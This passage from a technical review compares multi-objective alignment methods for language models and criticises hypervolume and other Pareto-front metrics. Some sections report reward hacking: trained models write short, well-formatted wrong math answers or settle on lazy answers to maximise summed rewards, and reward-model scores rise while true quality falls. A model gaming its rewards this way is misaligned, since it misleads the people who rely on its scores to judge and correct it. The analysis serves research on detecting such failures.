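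MO-ODPO's results can change a lot with a new implementation. In Lee and colleagues' version, the front was still collapsed after four epochs, and they left the method out of their main comparison. They attribute the collapse to their setup rather than the method, because Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters instead of using LoRA. Model size may not be the main reason, because Gupta and colleagues also got a well-spread front from the smallest model they tried, PaLM 2 XXS. Their models had already learned to follow instructions, which may have made it easier to learn to use the weights in the prompt.

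### What the other comparisons add

In Gupta and colleagues' own experiments, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, RiC and a model trained by reinforcement learning with the weights in its prompt, but not that of the averaged online DPO specialists. They don't report hypervolume, but they had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each baseline. A method won a prompt if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'. The reinforcement learning model came closest, which suggests that putting the weights in the prompt mattered at least as much as using online DPO.

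Ren and colleagues compared their conditioned model with DPO policies on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their hypervolumes were:

| Option | GPT-2 | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate policies | 0.1767 | 0.1687 |
| Two specialists, averaged | 0.1840 | 0.1427 |
| One weight-conditioned model | 0.1942 | 0.1689 |

One model appears to have matched eleven on Alpaca-7B, but the tie is weak evidence that one can replace eleven, because training seems to have barely improved either. Ren and colleagues measured the models' losses on preference comparisons, not the scores of responses that the models wrote. Before training, the DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.693, on every comparison. If the measured error is the DPO loss, an untrained model would already have a hypervolume of (1.1 − 0.693)² ≈ 0.1655 relative to the reference point (1.1, 1.1). The eleven policies and the single model both improved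 on that by only about 2%, and the averaged specialists did worse than an untrained model. The GPT-2 results are more informative, since the single model's hypervolume was 17% above the untrained level and the eleven policies' was 7% above it.

Ren and colleagues also tested five objectives, but with small networks that rank web pages. One conditioned network achieved 24% more hypervolume than eleven separate networks. Training it took a bit more than a quarter of the time needed to train the eleven, a smaller reduction than with the language models.

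He, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *One Model for All* that their steerable model, MOC, beat its baselines on hypervolume, control over responses and weight vectors it hadn't seen in training. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card.

In all of these studies, one model can produce good compromises, but the results for the alternatives conflict. Averaged specialists beat separate policies on GPT-2 but lost to them on Alpaca-7B. RiC's front was competitive in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but in Lee and colleagues' tests RiC had the smallest hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness. A ranking of methods from one paper may therefore not hold for another model or dataset.

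### Comparing a steerable model with HaM's heads

None of these papers tests HaM, which trains several policies jointly as heads on one transformer. Ren and colleagues cite it as concurrent work but don't compare it with their method. The nearest evidence is from Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that HaM did better than RiC. MAESTRO and MO-ODPO also did better than RiC, but we can't infer from this which of the three is best.

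A fair comparison of HaM and MAESTRO would start both from the same model and give them the same reward models, training time and number of trained parameters. HaM learns from reward-weighted examples, while MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning, so if MAESTRO did better, the cause could be its training method rather than its single steerable policy. Researchers could separate these effects by training a weight-conditioned model on HaM's reward-weighted log-likelihood and comparing it with HaM's heads.

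The evaluation should use five points for each method, because a steerable model tested at eleven settings would naturally cover more area than five heads. Each point should be an average over all the test prompts, not just a cluster. Researchers should report the steerable model's full range separately, since its main advantage is offering intermediate trade-offs.

### Whether the data sets the limit

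Adding more models may not help if the training data contains no good compromises. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed GAPO, investigated this for DPO-based methods in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. They looked at conflicting preference comparisons, in which each response is better on a different objective. In BeaverTails, 54% of comparisons conflict on helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several qualities, the share rises from 12% with three objectives to 18% with five.

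Li and colleagues made training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the comparisons conflicted. On each set, they trained MODPO policies and DPO specialists, then averaged the specialists. As the share of conflicts rose, the fronts got worse for both methods on both datasets. At 90%, the averaged specialists were hardly better than the model before training.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let d be the DPO margin, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the first response relative to the second. If the first response wins on objective 1 and the second on objective 2, the weighted loss is

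−w₁ log σ(d) − w₂ log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = w₁. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, d is about 1.39, so training favors the first response. With equal weights, d is 0, and the best policy leaves the two responses' relative probabilities unchanged from the start of training. This is true whether the developer trains a separate policy for equal weights or one model that takes the weights as an input.

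In the tax example, comparing a response about evading taxes with one about moving abroad can teach a model which to favor at each end of the front, but not to recommend legal deductions, because neither response mentions them.

Li and colleagues try to add the missing compromises. Their method, SIPO, works as follows:

1. Train one specialist per objective with DPO.
2. For each prompt with a conflicting comparison, multiply the specialists' probabilities at several weight vectors to generate new responses.
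3. Have the model suggest improvements to each response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a response only if the specialists and several averages of them all score it above both original responses. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average score.
5. Train the specialists again, with the new response preferred to each of the originals.

The new response wins on both objectives, so these comparisons no longer conflict. From 2,500 conflicting examples in BeaverTails, SIPO produced 2,102 such responses. Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness on the scales of the reward models they used for evaluation. Training again on the original comparisons did worse than SIPO, so the gains don't come only from extra training. Applying SIPO to comparisons that didn't conflict brought no improvement.

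The new responses were less successful than the filter's scores suggest. The outside reward models scored those for BeaverTails as much more harmless than the originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful original. The HelpSteer responses scored better on both objectives, by 6% for correctness and 27% for verbosity. The filter may overrate the new responses because its formula uses the probability of a response under each model without comparing it with the probability under the starting model. Models tend to give high probability to text they generated, so their own responses have an advantage.

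SIPO's standard is also too strict for some useful compromises. The advice to claim legal deductions scores 0.7 on both objectives, but a perfect filter would reject it because it is less helpful than the advice to evade taxes. A response can pass such a filter only if neither original response is already on the front, so SIPO can help only in those cases.

Li and colleagues found that removing conflicts raised the policies' scores but narrowed the range of trade-offs they covered. This fits MAESTRO's collapse on objectives that barely conflict. The model probably needs conflicting comparisons in its training data to learn what the weights mean, and non-conflicting ones to learn better compromises.

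MAESTRO and MO-ODPO depend less on the dataset because they learn from responses they generate during training, so they can find compromises missing from the dataset. For methods that learn from fixed comparisons, researchers could repeat the test with 0% to 90% conflicts on both a weight-conditioned model and eleven separate policies. If both fronts worsened equally as conflicts increased, the data would be the limit. If the weight-conditioned model's front worsened more, the limit would be at least partly due to using one model for every weight vector.

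## What the measured fronts show

Most comparisons of fronts use hypervolume, the area that a set of policies dominates. A larger area doesn't always mean a better choice of policies, because the area depends on the reference point researchers choose and on reward models that can be wrong.

### Where the measurement starts

Suppose that one method produces two policies, at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), and another produces a single policy at (0.6, 0.55). None of the three dominates another. The reference point decides which method has the larger hypervolume:

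| Reference point | Pair of policies | Single policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
| (0.3, 0.25) | 0.025 + 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.065 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The higher reference point shrinks the rectangles of specialized policies the most. The policy at (0.8, 0.3) is only 0.05 above that point on the second objective, so its rectangle becomes a thin strip.

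Researchers often take the reference point from their own results. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst score on each objective across all its experiments. With only the two methods above, this rule gives (0.4, 0.3), and the single policy covers an area of 0.05 while the pair covers 0. Adding a useless baseline that scores (0, 0) moves the reference point there, and the pair then covers 0.40 to the single policy's 0.33. Lee and colleagues set the reference point below the worst score by a tenth of each objective's range, so that policies at the ends of a front still cover some area, but adding the useless baseline reverses the ranking under this rule too.

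Which method is better for someone depends on how they weight the objectives. If the first objective is helpfulness, the single policy is best for anyone who gives it a weight between about 0.43 and 0.56, and one of the pair is best for everyone else. If people's weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 87% of them would do better with the pair. If most people wanted a rough balance, most would do better with the single policy. Hypervolume doesn't reflect which weights are common.

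The units of the rewards matter less, because doubling every helpfulness score, including the reference point's, doubles every hypervolume and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the size of a hypervolume depends on those units, so readers cannot compare MAESTRO's 10.59 with ParetoHqD's 0.75.

Nonlinear changes of scale can alter the ranking. Lee and colleagues score humor by a classifier's raw output instead of the probability that an answer is funny. If the raw output is the log-odds, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 points to the score, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4. On the probability scale, the first improvement is more than four times as large as the second.

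### Other indicators

Researchers add other indicators because a single area doesn't show how the points are arranged.

| Indicator | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring points | Low |
| Sparsity | Average squared gap between neighboring points | Low |
| Maximum spread | Range of scores on each objective, combined over all objectives | High |
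| Inverted generational distance (IGD) | Average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest policy | Low |

Spacing and sparsity can be used to find holes in a front, but a set of nearly identical policies scores very well on both. Maximum spread is small for such a set, but it is large for a set containing only a reckless policy and one that refuses everything.

IGD measures quality and coverage together, but it requires a reference front. The true front is unknown, since training can stop short of it without any sign. Tan and colleagues therefore pool the policies from every method and use those that no other policy dominates as the reference front.

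In the example above, this pooled front contains all three policies. The pair has an IGD of 0.08, which is better than the single policy's 0.19. But pooling favors whichever method contributes the most points, since each of those points adds zero to its IGD. IGD also wouldn't show if every method fell far short of the true front.

Tan and colleagues also report preference compliance, the cosine similarity between the weight vector and the reward vector, which equals 1 when the two are proportional. Their method stayed above 0.9 on BeaverTails, but this is weak evidence that the weights control the model's behavior. A model that ignored the weights and always scored equally on both objectives would average 0.90 over the six weight vectors they used. Their histograms are better evidence, since the distribution of rewards shifts steadily as the weights change.

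### Rewards that rise while answers get worse

The axes of these plots usually show scores from reward models, often the same ones used to train the policies. Over-optimization occurs when further training raises a reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in 2023, using a stronger reward model as the standard for quality.

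A reward model can cause this even if it is accurate on average, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Its score is a response's true value plus an error, and training favors high-scoring responses, including those with large positive errors. If a hundred responses are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response will score about 2.5 too high on average.

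The ends of a front are probably most at risk, because training there optimizes one reward model with little to restrain it. For example, the original plot of the HH-RLHF results showed a trade-off, but when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with new reward models, the half of every method's front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both axes.

Combining rewards can cause a further problem even when each reward measures the right thing. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on math problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

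The table gives the paper's results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three math benchmarks. AMRP, the method the paper proposes, raises the weights of objectives that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

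The fixed-weight policy has a higher average score than the AMRP policy, although it solved far fewer problems. It also has a larger hypervolume, covering 33% of the possible volume measured from zero, compared with 30% for AMRP. Neither policy dominates the other, so readers can tell which is better only if they know that accuracy matters most.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on a sum of rewards can favor the easier one. In one setting of its model, a careful way of answering is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a lazy way is correct 10% of the time and always short. The careful way earns 1.01 points on average and the lazy way 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of GRPO then converges to the lazy way from any starting point. Both ways are on the front, because each scores higher than the other on one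 of the two rewards.

In this example, any weight on correctness above 0.53 would solve the problem. In real training, reducing the weight on the easier reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

Li and colleagues' solution, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for the easier reward only when the answer is correct. They tested it on Qwen3-4B with brevity as the easier reward. After training on the plain sum of the two rewards, the model solved 22% of problems within four attempts. With their method it solved 58%, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

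Rescaling the rewards doesn't seem to be enough to prevent collapse. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to optimize whichever rewards vary most, for instance by making translations readable but unfaithful. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately to correct this, but Li and colleagues found that it also collapsed in their experiments.

Researchers could detect these failures because math problems have correct answers to check against. A similar failure could go unnoticed on fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no such check.

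### Pareto-Lenient Consensus and a second judge

Scoring the same policies in a different way is a partial check. Tan and colleagues scored policies from their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), with both reward models and a language model as a judge.

PLC is meant to move training past Pareto-stationary points, where MGDA stops. It reduces an objective's influence when that objective would lose from an action but the others would gain. Like PAMA, it gives each token an advantage for each objective. If one objective's advantage is negative and the combined advantage S of the others is positive, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

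m = 2 / (1 + exp(S/τ))

where τ controls how quickly the penalty fades. With two objectives, S is just the other objective's advantage.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.6 for helpfulness and −0.8 for harmlessness, with equal weights. The weighted sum is −0.1, so ordinary training would discourage the token. With τ = 0.5, m is about 0.46 and the sum becomes roughly 0.12, so PLC encourages it. The "consensus" here is helpfulness overriding harmlessness, which is worrying.

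Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged responses to 500 prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. The table gives the results for equal weights and for two policies, each trained on a single objective. The labels of these two policies appear to be swapped in the paper, so the table assigns them by their rewards.

| Method | Judge: helpfulness | Judge: harmlessness | Reward: helpfulness | Reward: harmlessness |
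|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

PLC has the highest average under both judge and reward-model scoring. The two methods' rankings of the six policies have a correlation of 0.89 for helpfulness but only 0.31 for harmlessness. GAPO ranks second according to the judge and fifth according to the reward model. One likely reason is that the judge's instructions penalize needless refusals, which the harmlessness reward model may reward.

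The disagreement between the reward models and the judge changes which policies are on the front. The front consists of PLC and the harmlessness-only policy under the reward models' scores, but PLC and the helpfulness-only policy under the judge's scores. A developer who wanted to offer two policies would therefore pair PLC with a different policy depending on the scorer.

The evidence for PLC's whole front is weaker than the evidence for this one point. Tan and colleagues report that PLC's front lay outside those of the other methods and that its hypervolume on BeaverTails was about 32% larger than RiC's. But these results rely only on reward-model scores, because the judge scored policies only at equal weights.

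The judge's scores are also an imperfect measure. They averaged 7.49 for PLC with the eight-billion-parameter model and 7.56 with a one-billion-parameter model, while the reward models gave the larger one clearly higher scores. People would probably see a difference between the two sizes, though responses limited to 128 tokens may be too short to show much of one.

A second scorer helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that correlated errors can persist even when developers combine several reward models. Tan et al. and Lee et al. appear to use the same three reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, two of them built on GPT-2, so their papers don't provide independent evidence about methods that both tested, such as rewarded soups and RiC.

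### Fronts that come from luck

Even with a perfect scorer, keeping only the non-dominated points makes a front look better than it is, because policies that look better due to sampling error are more likely to be kept.

Suppose eleven policies all have true scores of (0.5, 0.5). Researchers test each on its own sample of 50 prompts, and scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.35, so each policy's average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors on the two objectives are independent, about three of the eleven policies will be non-dominated on average. Their plotted scores will always slope downwards, as they would in a real trade-off, because otherwise one policy would dominate another. The measured points might be (0.58, 0.47), (0.54, 0.54) and (0.47, 0.58), which cover an area of 0.33, although the true area is 0.25.

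Testing every policy on the same prompts removes some of this noise from the comparison, because a hard prompt lowers all the scores. Guo and colleagues do this within each generation of EvoPref but draw new prompts for the next one. Their published procedure doesn't rescore the adapters already in the archive, so an adapter scored on an easy batch can keep its place against a better one scored on a harder batch.

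Researchers can correct the final scores by selecting the non-dominated policies on one set of prompts and plotting their scores on a held-out set. In the example with eleven identical policies, the three selected ones would average (0.5, 0.5) again on the new prompts, and the apparent trade-off would mostly disappear.

Tan and colleagues report how much scores vary between prompts but not between training runs. With 500 prompts, PLC's 0.53-point lead over GAPO in helpfulness is about four standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. A lucky training run still might, and researchers would need to repeat the training to check, because testing the same models on new prompts can't rule that out.

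Repeated runs like those of Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues show how much the hypervolume varies. But averaging the hypervolumes doesn't remove the bias, because noise inflates each one. It would be better to average the reward vectors for each weight vector across runs, then calculate one hypervolume from the averages.

### Single answers and human ratings

Two policies with similar averages can differ in their worst answers. In Tan and colleagues' results, the helpfulness-only policy received an average harmlessness score of 8.47 from the judge, with a standard deviation of 2.78, while the harmlessness-only policy averaged 8.71, with a standard deviation of 1.66.

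On a scale with a maximum of 10, the variance can't exceed (10 − mean) × (mean − lowest score). The helpfulness-only policy must therefore have given at least one answer that scored 3 or lower. The other policy's figures are consistent with every answer scoring 6 or higher. The average doesn't show how many answers fall below a given limit, which a developer concerned about rare but serious harm would want to know.

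The sample answers show that a high-scoring policy can give odd responses. When a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, PLC's answer began with "Yes", described ticket costs as a form of unfair taxation, and then recommended paying all fees that the law requires. Tan and colleagues present this answer as constructive advice. GAPO's answer to the same user was that there was a warrant out for their arrest.

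Another example compares answers to one question about flight attendants' training at six weight settings. The answers mostly became more detailed as the first weight rose to 0.7, but at 0.9 the model replied that it didn't understand the question, a failure that a smooth curve of averages would hide.

Researchers can also compare policies prompt by prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines a separate Pareto front for each prompt in image generation. For language models, researchers could sample several responses to the same prompt from every policy and count how often one policy's response dominates another's. This would reveal a policy that does well on average but gives needlessly bad answers to a particular kind of question.

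None of these experiments includes human ratings of responses from several points along a front. Tan and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to check whether responses match a user's weights, which makes it hard to tell a better trade-off from overfitting to the reward models.

Human raters could test whether people notice the differences the plot shows between neighboring points. They would see two responses to the same prompt, one from each policy, and say which is more helpful and which is more harmless. If raters favor one policy 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons are usually enough to detect the difference. A front with eleven points has ten neighboring pairs, so testing both objectives would take about 4,000 judgements.

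The measured fronts also exclude the largest current models. Most come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion, but they studied reward hacking and did not map a front. A more capable model might find good compromises that a small one misses, which would make the conflict between objectives milder. It might also be better at exploiting errors in a reward model, in which case its plotted front would improve more than its answers.
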